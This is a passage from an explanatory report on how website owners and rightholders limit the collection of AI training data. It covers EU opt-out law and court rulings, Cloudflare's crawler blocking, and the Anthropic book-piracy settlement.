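Lighthouse photographers would find it harder to limit a developer's supply of images. Nearly all of them would have to opt out before the developer ran short of lighthouse photos, and tourists would keep posting theirs.

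## What does the law add to an opt-out?

In the EU, a photographer's opt-out can have legal force even if no other photographer opts out. Copying a protected work normally requires the rightholder's permission, but EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining that often lets AI developers copy without it. A valid opt-out removes that exception for her work, so a developer that then copies her picture for training infringes her copyright unless another exception applies. To win a case, she would have to show that her opt-out took the right form and that the developer copied her picture, both of which are difficult.

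### The European rule

The exception is in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It lets anyone, including a commercial developer, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The directive defines mining broadly, as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as "patterns, trends and correlations".

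Article 4(3) contains the opt-out, which lawyers call a rights reservation. The exception does not cover a work if its rightholder has "expressly reserved" its use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for content publicly available online.

Research organisations have their own exception in Article 3, which has no opt-out. The photographer therefore can't use a reservation to keep her picture out of a university's research. If a company later downloads the picture from a link in a research dataset, it makes a new copy and needs its own legal basis, so her reservation matters again.

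The AI Act adds a duty that developers owe to the regulator. Article 53(1)(c) requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations. The photographer has to bring a claim about her own picture under the copyright directive, whereas the European Commission can examine a developer's whole procedure under the AI Act. The Commission could find that the developer ignores reservations without having to prove that any particular picture was in the data.

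According to one of the AI Act's recitals, the duty applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. Copyright normally covers only copying within a country's territory, so a developer that trained its model in Texas could dispute that the duty applies to it.

#### The Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet this duty. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, as specified in RFC 9309, and to respect other suitable machine-readable protocols. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the AI Act.

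As Lawenda notes, the code states that following it does not amount to complying with EU copyright law. It also leaves rightholders free to reserve their rights by other appropriate means. A developer could honour every robots.txt file it reads and still lose a copyright case to a photographer who had reserved her rights in the image's HTTP header.

Robots.txt may come to matter in privacy law too. Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* discusses proposed guidelines under which robots.txt and captchas would help determine whether someone may lawfully scrape personal data. That could help people like the tenant, who may care more about what a page reveals about him than about who owns its copyright.

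#### Enforcement and the missing list

The duty to respect reservations has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The photographer can send the Commission evidence, but she can't make it open a case.

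The Commission has also promised a list of accepted opt-out protocols. It consulted on them from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, but Lawenda reports that it had published no list by October. Until the Commission publishes one, a shopkeeper whose host has added a Content Signals line can't be sure that developers have to read it.

Developers want to influence what the list contains. Wham (2026) warned in *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology-industry policy site, that the Commission might mandate opt-out mechanisms that don't work and make AI development in Europe more expensive. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) calls for clear criteria for valid reservations and for standard machine-readable formats. Rightholders would also benefit from that certainty, unless the list left out the format they already used.

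### What counts as machine-readable

EU countries have written the opt-out into national law in different ways. In Germany, an opt-out for online works is effective only if it is machine-readable. Polish law requires a machine-readable format "together with metadata", which a plain robots.txt file might not satisfy on a strict reading. The Czech and Hungarian laws require machine-readable means, and in Hungary the rightholder must object in advance. Slovak law doesn't require any particular form, although Lawenda notes that it must be interpreted in line with the directive.

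In the best-known dispute, *Kneschke v LAION*, the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued the non-profit behind the LAION-5B dataset. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a picture agency's website while building the dataset, so that software could compare the picture with its caption. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary language, banned automated programs from the site.

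The Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, so it did not have to decide whether the terms were a valid reservation. It still remarked that a refusal written in ordinary language might be machine-readable. Quintais, a copyright scholar whom Lawenda quotes, calls this "contrary to Recital 18" of the directive.

The court's remark has some appeal, because a company that sells a model for reading contracts can't easily argue that software is unable to understand the words "no bots". But even a careful developer would get some sites' terms wrong, because its crawler would have to find the relevant terms on millions of sites, in many languages, and work out which content they covered.

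Kneschke lost again in December 2025. The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg said that it was disputed whether an opt-out in ordinary language counts as machine-readable, and that the machine-readability requirement was not tied to a particular technology. It found that he had not shown that software could have processed the agency's terms in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. On this approach, wording that was ineffective in 2021 could be binding in 2026 because software has improved.

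Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026 and is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If the court decides the case under the research exception, it may not settle whether a refusal written in ordinary language is valid.

Whether refusals in terms pages count as opt-outs would make little difference for most websites. Lawenda estimated that such refusals appear on at most 0.092% of reachable sites in the five countries studied. Counting them would increase the number of German opt-outs by about 5%. The effect on images could be much larger, because a few big services hold so many of them, and Lee and colleagues found that these services often prohibit scraping in their terms. But most of those terms did not mention AI, so a court would also have to decide whether a general ban on scraping is an "express" reservation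 against mining.

#### Amsterdam and Budapest

Robots.txt is machine-readable, but it can still fail to reserve rights. In October 2024, in a dispute between HowardsHome, a news monitoring service, and publishers including DPG Media, the District Court of Amsterdam held that the publishers' robots.txt was insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

The decision implies that a site that blocks only GPTBot may have reserved its rights against OpenAI and nobody else. Among the sites that Lawenda found opting out by blocking crawlers by name, between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) named the crawlers of only one operator.

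Arguably, a collector should treat a robots.txt file that blocks every AI crawler its owner knows of as a general refusal. The owner has made their wishes fairly clear, and can't name a crawler that doesn't exist yet. But a publisher may block OpenAI and welcome a company that has paid for a licence, so a list of blocked crawlers doesn't always mean the publisher refuses them all. The shared robots.txt token would avoid this problem for generative AI training because it names a use rather than a crawler.

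In December 2024, about five weeks after the Amsterdam decision, the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine indexing a website. It also treated large-scale scraping and indexing as text and data mining, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*. The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because robots.txt can be a valid way to object even if a particular file doesn't object to everyone.

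### The Advocate General's opinion

The EU's Court of Justice could settle some of these questions for all member states. In its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian company that runs web portals accuses Google of training its Gemini models on the portals' articles and reusing the articles in the chatbot's answers.

On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's Advocates General, advised it not to answer the two questions about training. Judges often follow an Advocate General's independent advice but don't have to. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release in Spanish, gives two reasons for the advice: there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. The second reason matters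 because Like Company does not claim copyright in the articles and relies instead on a special right of press publishers that covers only online uses.

Szpunar discussed training anyway. In his view, it involves copying protected works, but the text and data mining exception generally permits this. Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case* reports that Like Company had argued the exception shouldn't apply because training harmed the company economically and wasn't scientific research. The second argument is weak, since only Article 3 is limited to research.

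The economic argument is more serious. Under international and EU law, a copyright exception must pass a three-step test. It must cover a special case, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. Szpunar (2026) concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that applying the mining exception to AI training passes this test. But he cautioned that on the hypothetical questions he would sometimes express "a provisional view only", which he might refine in later cases.

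His view of reservations is generous to rightholders. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he named robots.txt as a common way to opt out and also accepted Google-Extended. In his view, even terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. That is close to the Regional Court of Hamburg's remark, but the reliability condition means someone would have to test what crawlers can do. He also said that collectors must not take works from obviously illegal sources or bypass technical protections.

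#### Silence and consent

Szpunar treated a publisher's silence differently for articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. He rejected Google's argument that publishers who make articles freely accessible implicitly agree to their reuse, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). A publisher that hasn't opted out may therefore be unable to prevent training on its articles but still have a claim if a chatbot's answer copies their wording too closely, though the chatbot remains free to repeat the facts.

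In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google. Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. If a publisher can't afford to refuse, a right to refuse gives it little bargaining power.

The European Publishers Council argues that publishers can't block Googlebot without losing readers from search, though Google's separate AI controls have since weakened that argument. The council's other objection still applies: blocking crawlers makes publishers responsible for preventing the use of their work, when developers are the ones who want to use it.

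### Whose refusal is it?

Article 4(3) refers to a reservation by the rightholders. But most robots.txt files belong to whoever runs the site, and a host or shop platform may have written them. When someone else sets the opt-out for the rightholder, it is unclear whether the rightholder has reserved anything.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg faced a similar question in Kneschke's case and attributed the picture agency's reservation to him because the agency was his licensee under a contract. So a photographer doesn't have to write every refusal herself. But an agency has permission to sell her pictures, while a hosting company like Shoptet normally just provides the website. Lawenda considers it legally open whether a host's default counts as the rightholder's decision. The answer could decide the legal status of many refusals, since vendor defaults produced between 15% and 78% of the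 opt-outs on the domain lists in the five countries.

The best argument for counting default opt-outs is that people often act through others. If a shopkeeper pays Shoptet to run her site and leaves on a setting she can see, she has arguably adopted it. The argument is weaker if nobody told her the setting existed. Lawenda suggests that platforms could disclose the default to their customers or ask new customers to choose. Disclosure would preserve more opt-outs, but asking would give better evidence that the owner meant to refuse.

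A developer that follows robots.txt can obey the file whoever wrote it, without settling this dispute. The dispute matters when a developer has ignored a preset refusal and needs a defence.

It is less clear whether an opt-out covers copies on other people's sites. Suppose the photographer has refused mining on her own site, but the travel blog that reposted her picture has not. A developer could argue that she reserved only the copy on her site. She could reply that the directive protects the work and that the blog's owner cannot waive her rights. If the blog posted the picture without her permission, she could also dispute whether the developer had lawful access to it. The directive does not specify which copies a reservation covers, and robots.txt, the means of refusal that courts have discussed most, applies only to the site that hosts it.

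### Proving that a work was used

Even if the photographer reserved her rights perfectly, she has to prove that the developer copied her picture, that it did so after she refused, and that EU copyright law applied where the copying took place. Kneschke could point to his picture in a public dataset, but the large developers don't publish their datasets.

Like Company shows the difficulty of proving training without such evidence. Its example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre-long pool and environmental concerns, neither of which was in the article. This answer doesn't show whether the article was in the training data. A more accurate answer wouldn't have proved that it was, because Gemini could have retrieved the page.

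Near-exact copying is better evidence. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society for musicians, after OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the text and data mining exception did not cover this. Such evidence is available for popular works that appear many times in the training data, and the photographer's picture probably isn't one of them.

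According to Cornelißen, Szpunar's answer is that rightholders can look at the training summaries that the AI Act requires. At present they can't learn much from them, because those the AI Accountability Lab assessed in August did not name the specific websites crawled. A list of websites would help the photographer, but it wouldn't show which pictures a developer took from each one.

Lawmakers could instead create a presumption that a developer used a work unless the developer shows otherwise. The photographer might first have to produce some sign of use, and the developer would then have to open its records. Biga treats such a presumption as one of the barriers to data access that the EU's opt-out avoids. Developers would bear the cost of answering claims about works they never used, but they know what is in their training data, and rightholders usually have no way to find out.

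### The United States and the United Kingdom

American copyright law has no text and data mining exception for rightholders to opt out of. Developers rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on its market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use on the facts before them, though they disagreed about how much weight to give harm to authors' markets. Neither decision depended on whether the authors had opted out. If training is fair use, it is lawful even when an author has opted out. Otherwise it requires permission, which an author doesn't give merely by not opting out.

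Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, claimed in its lawsuit against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt broke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). That law prohibits circumventing a technological measure, such as encryption on a film disc, that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It does not require the publisher to win the argument about fair use first.

In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to the lawn. That fits the warning in RFC 9309, since a crawler can ignore the file without breaking or bypassing anything.

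The ruling doesn't bind other American courts, and it left Ziff Davis's main copyright claims in place. Parties normally can't appeal this kind of partial dismissal until the rest of the case ends. For now, a robots.txt file can take away a developer's legal exception in the EU, but the only American court to rule on the question found that it doesn't count as a lock.

The United Kingdom considered copying the European rule. British law already has a text and data mining exception, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed extending it to commercial AI training, with an opt-out for rightholders and more transparency from developers. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against the plan. A year later, the government reported that only 3% of respondents to its online survey supported its preferred option, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence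 in every case. People who respond to a consultation are not a representative sample, but this result made the plan hard to defend. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

The existing British rule is stricter than the EU's because commercial developers generally need permission to copy works in the UK for training. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. An opt-in rule like this can also fail to protect a photographer if developers do their copying abroad.

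### What collectors have changed

The EU's opt-out has probably made large developers take robots.txt more seriously, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures. OpenAI told site owners how to block GPTBot in August 2023, a year before the AI Act came into force. The copyright directive already applied by then, but OpenAI was also facing public criticism and the threat of lawsuits. The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues appeared in 2025, before the Commission could impose fines, so they can't show whether crawlers behaved better afterwards.

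Since then, some developers have made more specific promises. Several signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to a procedure that the Commission can check. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support for the shared token less than three months after enforcement began. The timing suggests the law may have encouraged them, though publishers had been asking for a simpler signal for years. Meta, which did not sign the code, has made no comparable promise.

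The court cases have helped individuals less. Kneschke has lost twice, the Dutch publishers' opt-out was too narrow, and Szpunar wants the Court of Justice to leave the questions about training in Like Company unanswered. GEMA won because of what OpenAI's models had memorised, not because OpenAI had ignored an opt-out. None of these courts has held an AI developer liable for training on a work after a valid opt-out.

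Developers can fairly say they need to know which refusals count and can't practically negotiate a licence for every page on the web. Biga adds that copyright still protects rightholders after training, when a model's output copies their work. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals, without solving the problem of creators' consent.

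Those are reasons to be careful about replacing the opt-out with compulsory licensing, but they don't justify making the photographer prove what only the developer can see. Her reservation is most useful when the developer already intends to comply, because the law then gives its staff a reason to build the filter and check that it works. If the developer ignores her reservation, she will rarely be able to enforce her legal right alone.

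## Does blocking crawlers work better than asking them?

If the photographer doubts that a collector will respect her refusal, she can block its crawler. A line in robots.txt is a request that a crawler can ignore. With a block, the server checks each attempt to load a page and refuses those from crawlers. This doesn't depend on the collector's cooperation, but the server has to be able to distinguish crawlers from human readers.

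Many sites leave blocking to a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers keep copies of a site's files and deliver them to visitors. Requests reach the CDN first, so it can turn crawlers away before they reach the site. The most important CDN here is Cloudflare. In *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 announcement from the company, Lee and Becker put its share at more than 20% of web domains.

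### How a network recognises a crawler

GPTBot is easy to recognise because it gives its name and visits from IP addresses that OpenAI publishes. Cloudflare's *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles* asks all AI bots to identify themselves this way but concedes that the method is flawed.

Under a newer scheme called Web Bot Auth, a crawler signs its requests with a private key, and the CDN checks the signature with a matching public key published by the crawler's operator. An impostor can copy the name "GPTBot" but can't produce the signature. The scheme depends on crawlers cooperating, as sysdesign-wiki's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) notes. It can't expose a scraper that sends unsigned requests and identifies itself as Chrome.

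When a crawler poses as a browser, the CDN has to judge it by behaviour, such as how fast it requests pages and whether its connection looks like that of the browser it claims to be. This judgement is an estimate, so a filter strict enough to stop more scrapers will also turn away some people with unusual browsers. According to Cloudflare's documentation, its AI Crawl Control tool identifies AI crawlers only by the user-agent string on the free plan, and detects more on paid plans.

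A blocked crawler usually receives a short error, such as "403 Forbidden", instead of the page. If the site can't tell whether a visitor is a crawler, it may send a challenge, which an ordinary browser can often complete in the background. Like robots.txt, a block doesn't affect the travel blog's copy or anything already in an archive.

Site owners can also combine the two methods. *Robotcop* (Martinho, Allen and Duarte) describes a Cloudflare tool that shows which AI services disobey a site's robots.txt and lets the owner enforce the file's rules by blocking requests that break them.

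### What Cloudflare changed in 2025 and 2026

Cloudflare has offered a one-click block on AI crawlers since July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. In July 2025, it began asking the owner of every new domain whether to allow AI bots, according to CryptoRank's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping data*.

On 1 July 2026 the company split the single block into three controls. "Search" covers crawlers that build an index, "Agent" covers bots acting for a person in real time, and "Training" covers crawlers that collect data for models. Lee and Becker also announced that, from 15 September, new domains would block training and agent bots by default on pages with ads. They reasoned that an ad suggests the owner wants a person to see the page. A crawler used for both search and training, such as Googlebot, would have fallen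 under the strictest applicable rule, so a site that blocked training would also have shut it out.

Cloudflare backed away from both plans before they took effect. On 21 August it announced Bot Preference Sync, which copies an owner's dashboard choices into robots.txt. Lee explains in *Say it once* that some crawlers disregard a site's stated preferences when they don't match what the site actually blocks. Cloudflare also updates the list of crawler names in the file, so the photographer would no longer have to keep track of new bots herself.

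The same August announcement changed Cloudflare's default. New customers who say they earn money from ads on a domain start with training disallowed, and everyone else starts with no restrictions. Lacsina's *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* reported on 15 September that the July plan had come into force, including for existing free customers who had not chosen a setting. The August announcement is later than that plan, so its milder default is probably the one in force. Neither default would help the photographer, whose portfolio carries no ads, unless she changed the setting herself.

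*Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes the four settings that the training control has had since 15 September.

| Setting | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Can fetch pages | Can fetch pages |
| Disallow AI Training | Can't fetch pages | Can fetch pages, with a request not to train on them |
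| Block on pages with ads | Can't fetch those pages | Can't fetch those pages, even for search |
| Block | Can't fetch pages | Can't fetch pages, even for search |

Under "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare blocks OpenAI and Anthropic but only asks Google, Apple and Microsoft not to train on the site's content. Those three keep their access because search depends on it, so the site's owner has to trust them to honor the request.

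Cloudflare does attach conditions to that trust. A company that uses one crawler for both purposes must respect a no-training preference in robots.txt and let sites opt out of AI summaries. It must also show owners which of their pages it made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results. The photographer can't get that page-by-page information from her server log, but she would have to trust the search company to report it accurately.

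The arrangement also does not yet fully cover Bing. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs, while Microsoft aims to support the robots.txt version in Bing in early 2027. Until then, Bingbot can fetch pages from a site that has chosen "Disallow AI Training" without Microsoft reading the refusal, unless the owner also uses Microsoft's older page tags.

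### Has blocking reduced crawling?

About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, and under 1% refuse search, according to Rijo. That is far higher than the 1.3% of sites that Lawenda found opting out of AI training in five countries, though the two figures cover different groups of sites. A block at the network level doesn't have to appear in robots.txt, so counts of robots.txt files will miss some refusals. But the number of sites with a block doesn't measure how much data the blocks kept from collectors.

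Traffic from Bytespider, ByteDance's crawler, fell by 71.45% in the year after the one-click block appeared, according to *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking* (2026), a summary of Cloudflare's data. This is the closest thing to a measured effect of blocking. Bytespider was the large crawler that Liu and colleagues found ignoring robots.txt, so it is the kind of bot that a site owner would need to block.

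The fall is some evidence that blocking works, but there was no comparison group of sites without the block. ByteDance may have wanted less data that year, or collected some of it through a crawler that didn't identify itself. Blocking a crawler like GPTBot, which mostly obeys robots.txt anyway, mainly protects the site owner if the company changes its policy.

Cloudflare profits from crawler blocking. It sells bot protection, and its *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a test version of a service in which AI companies report their use of publishers' content and Cloudflare handles the billing and payouts. AI companies have more reason to pay through Cloudflare as more sites block crawlers. Cloudflare's traffic figures could still be accurate, but outsiders can't check them because they come from its own network.

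### Bots that get through

In June 2026 DataDome, another seller of bot protection, sent ten test bots to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited websites. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through without a block or a challenge, and only 2.4% stopped all ten. The remaining sites, about a third, stopped some.

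This test shows how few popular sites have strong protection. It is weaker evidence about how well blocking works on sites that try it, because DataDome didn't separate those from sites that welcome bots or have never thought about them. A homepage visit also gives a behavioural filter little activity to judge, so a filter that let a scraper in might still catch it when it requested ten thousand pages. The result is still discouraging for the photographer, because she can pay for a good filter on her own site, but the blogs and platforms that hold other copies of her work may have none.

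According to DataDome's traffic data, what it calls bad bots made 15.4% of the requests to its customers' sites between July 2025 and June 2026. Scraping accounted for 70.9% of those, or about 11% of all requests. Scraping grew by 185% over the year, while human traffic grew by 13%.

Much of that scraping has nothing to do with AI. Shops scrape each other's prices, for instance. DataDome also counts attempts it blocked, and its customers pay for protection partly because they expect to be scraped. We don't know what share of the scraped pages ended up in training sets.

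However, some firms sell web data or collect it to order, using software that resembles an ordinary visitor. If developers buy from these firms, blocking bots that identify themselves could shift some collection to bots that don't. Lee and Becker argue that new companies competing with established search companies also have an incentive to be evasive, because the established companies get training data through crawlers that sites can't realistically refuse.

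### Logins and paywalls

To block a crawler, a site has to recognise it. A login requirement avoids this problem by keeping out everyone without an account, including unknown scrapers, however well they imitate Chrome. A scraper can open an account, but the site can then close that account or limit how many pages it reads.

A paywall gives similar protection if the server checks for a subscription before sending the article. Many news sites instead send the full text and then hide it in the browser, which is how Common Crawl got their paywalled articles.

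AI tools sent more than eight times as many requests to login pages on DataDome's customer sites in June 2026 as in January. Some of these requests may have come from assistants signing in for their users and others from attempts at fraud, and the figure doesn't show how many got in. If a subscriber's assistant signs in with her password, the site has to decide whether to admit a bot sent by a paying reader, which is harder than deciding whether a visitor is human.

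In October 2026, Reddit moved towards having visitors log in. A login can block scrapers that haven't paid, but it doesn't necessarily keep posts out of training, because Reddit also licenses posts to Google and OpenAI. If the tenant once described his eviction on a forum like this, the login gives the platform more control over his post without giving him any.

The photographer can't easily use a login at all. She put the lighthouse picture online so that strangers would find it and buy prints.

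### What blocking costs

A site loses very few visitors by blocking a crawler that only collects training data. IT-Online reports a Cloudflare study in which Google crawled a site about 14 times for each reader it sent back, while some AI companies crawled 1,700 to 73,000 times per reader. Springnest's *Choosing how AI tools may use your content*, advice from a website host to its customers, says refusing training is the choice with the smallest downside because it doesn't affect whether a site appears in AI answers today.

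Businesses that refuse search or AI answers may lose customers. Springnest warns that direct bookings increasingly begin with a question to an assistant, so a guesthouse that blocks agents may be turning away guests. Lee says a furniture shop, for example, may want models to train on everything, so that its sofas come up when someone asks a chatbot for a recommendation.

Some crawlers collect pages for both training and search, which makes it harder to refuse one and allow the other. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* reports that 51.8% of crawling is for training, 8.6% is for search, and 36.6% is for mixed purposes. An owner who wants to be certain that mixed-purpose crawlers don't collect their pages for training has to block them and disappear from Google. The figure of under 1% suggests that hardly anyone does this.

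Blocking also affects people outside the dispute between websites and AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* argues that archivists and researchers had crawled the web peacefully for decades under the robots.txt custom, and that one-click blocking undermines this. The harm is hard to avoid when one crawler serves both groups. Common Crawl's archive, for example, supplies both AI developers and academics, so a site that blocks its crawler to keep its pages from developers also keeps them out of the academics' data.

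### One company's rule for millions of sites

By September 2025, Cloudflare was managing robots.txt files that refused AI training for more than 3.8 million domains (Cloudflare, 2025). Most people keep the default setting, so Cloudflare's choice of default can determine more refusals than its customers' own choices do. In July 2026 the company planned to block Googlebot from sites that refused training, but by September it had dropped the plan. Few of the affected site owners can have had any part in either decision.

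This power has also achieved something that individual owners couldn't, since a photographer who threatened to block Googlebot would have hurt only herself. Lee and Becker describe the prospect of losing trusted status across a fifth of web domains as "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare then announced a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse AI training and still appear in search.

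But Cloudflare also decides which crawlers count as trustworthy, while collecting payments from AI companies and renting computing to people who run bots. Tech Policy Press prefers open, community-driven solutions. Those would be fairer, but the IETF's working group has spent nearly two years on a common vocabulary without finishing it, while Cloudflare rewrote its rules twice in one summer.

Small crawler operators have fewer options than site owners, who can change their settings or move to another network. Cloudflare's basic protection blocks unverified bots by default, and Lee and Becker accept that their system of trust may not extend beyond those "who can afford to be identifiable". A student archiving local news sites would have to get the crawler verified by Cloudflare or ask each newspaper for an exception.

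## Which limits on collectors have changed what they take?

Cloudflare can block crawlers from the photographer's website, but it can't block them from the travel blog's copy of her lighthouse picture if the blog uses another network. A limit on the collector can cover both copies without her doing anything.

Limits on collectors apply at different stages. A source ban bars them from certain sources, such as pirate libraries. A consent rule requires them to get permission before using a work, usually through a licence that also sets a price. Data minimisation limits a company to collecting the personal data it needs, and a purpose limit stops it from reusing that data for something else. Disclosure duties require it to say publicly what it trained on. If a company breaks these rules, a regulator may order it to delete data or models, and a court may award damages.

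### Bought books and pirated books

The most detailed evidence of a developer changing its sources comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic got its books. In early 2021, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then took at least five million copies from Library Genesis and, in July 2022, at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

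Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another source of books. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team bought millions of printed books instead, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

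In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use. He ruled that scanning the printed ones was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each copy and only changed its format. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, which it had kept even after deciding not to train on them.

The ruling therefore limits how a developer gets a book more than how it uses the book. A novelist whose book Anthropic bought second-hand had no claim over the scanning or training, and earned nothing from the sale.

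Anthropic started looking for another source of books six months before the authors sued, so the lawsuit can't have caused the change. Its own messages suggest that legal risk did. This is unusually direct evidence that the threat of liability changed where a developer got its data, though Anthropic didn't collect fewer books as a result.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's ruling left the piracy claims for trial. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion for the 482,460 books in the case. Even the usual minimum of $750 per work would come to about $360 million. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* suggests these potential damages are why Anthropic settled after winning the argument about training. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

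Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. The exceptions are files that another legal duty requires it to keep. It can also keep its scans of printed books. The agreement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Authors can still sue over what Anthropic's models output.

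Anthropic doesn't have to delete any model. It states in the agreement that no part of the two pirate libraries was in the training data of its commercially released language models. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various models on parts of the pirated collections. Both could be true if Anthropic never released those models. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the requirement that it destroy files mentions Books3.

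A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Rightsholders had by then claimed 91.3% of the books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Some objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models or stop training on scanned books, but the judge ruled that these demands went beyond the settlement.

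The 91.3% claims rate in the Anthropic settlement is far higher than any opt-out rate for AI training. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10%. In this case, the administrator sent notices to almost 595,000 potential claimants, each book was worth about $3,000, and publishers could file claims too. The rate counts books, not people, so it doesn't show that nine in ten authors acted. But it suggests that people respond much more often when somebody has to find them and offer them money.

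Where a publishing contract is still in force, the publisher usually takes half of the payment. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that about $3,127 per claimed book would remain after fees, so an author who split it with a publisher would get roughly $1,560. Three law firms and a class member filed appeals in August. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November 2026 and would cover about 70% of each award.

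The settlement paid nothing for most of the seven million pirated copies. Some were duplicates, but the settlement also excluded books without a timely US copyright registration. Garzanti and other Italian publishers asked the court to include more works, and it refused. Owners of excluded books can still sue. So can those who opted out of the settlement, and about 100 of those authors and publishers have already filed their own cases.

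### Paying before training

A licence can give the author a say before training starts. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors $2,500 each for a three-year licence to train AI on their books, with the same amount going to the publisher. The deal covered only books whose authors agreed, so an author who ignored the offer was left out.

A licence changes what a developer takes only if the developer can't get the same material for less. HarperCollins charged $5,000 per book, but under Alsup's ruling an American developer can buy a used copy for a few dollars and scan it. Developers have more reason to license material they can't buy in a shop, such as a newspaper's archive.

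Competition law could also push a developer towards paying publishers. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech* describes an EU antitrust investigation, begun in December 2025, into whether Google broke competition rules by using publishers' content for AI and whether it paid them appropriately. If the European Commission required payment, a small publisher could benefit even without the bargaining power to pressure Google on its own.

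### Orders to delete models

The FTC can require a company to give up a model as well as the data behind it. Its first such order, in 2019, concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Mintz (2024) quotes the order as covering algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" that data.

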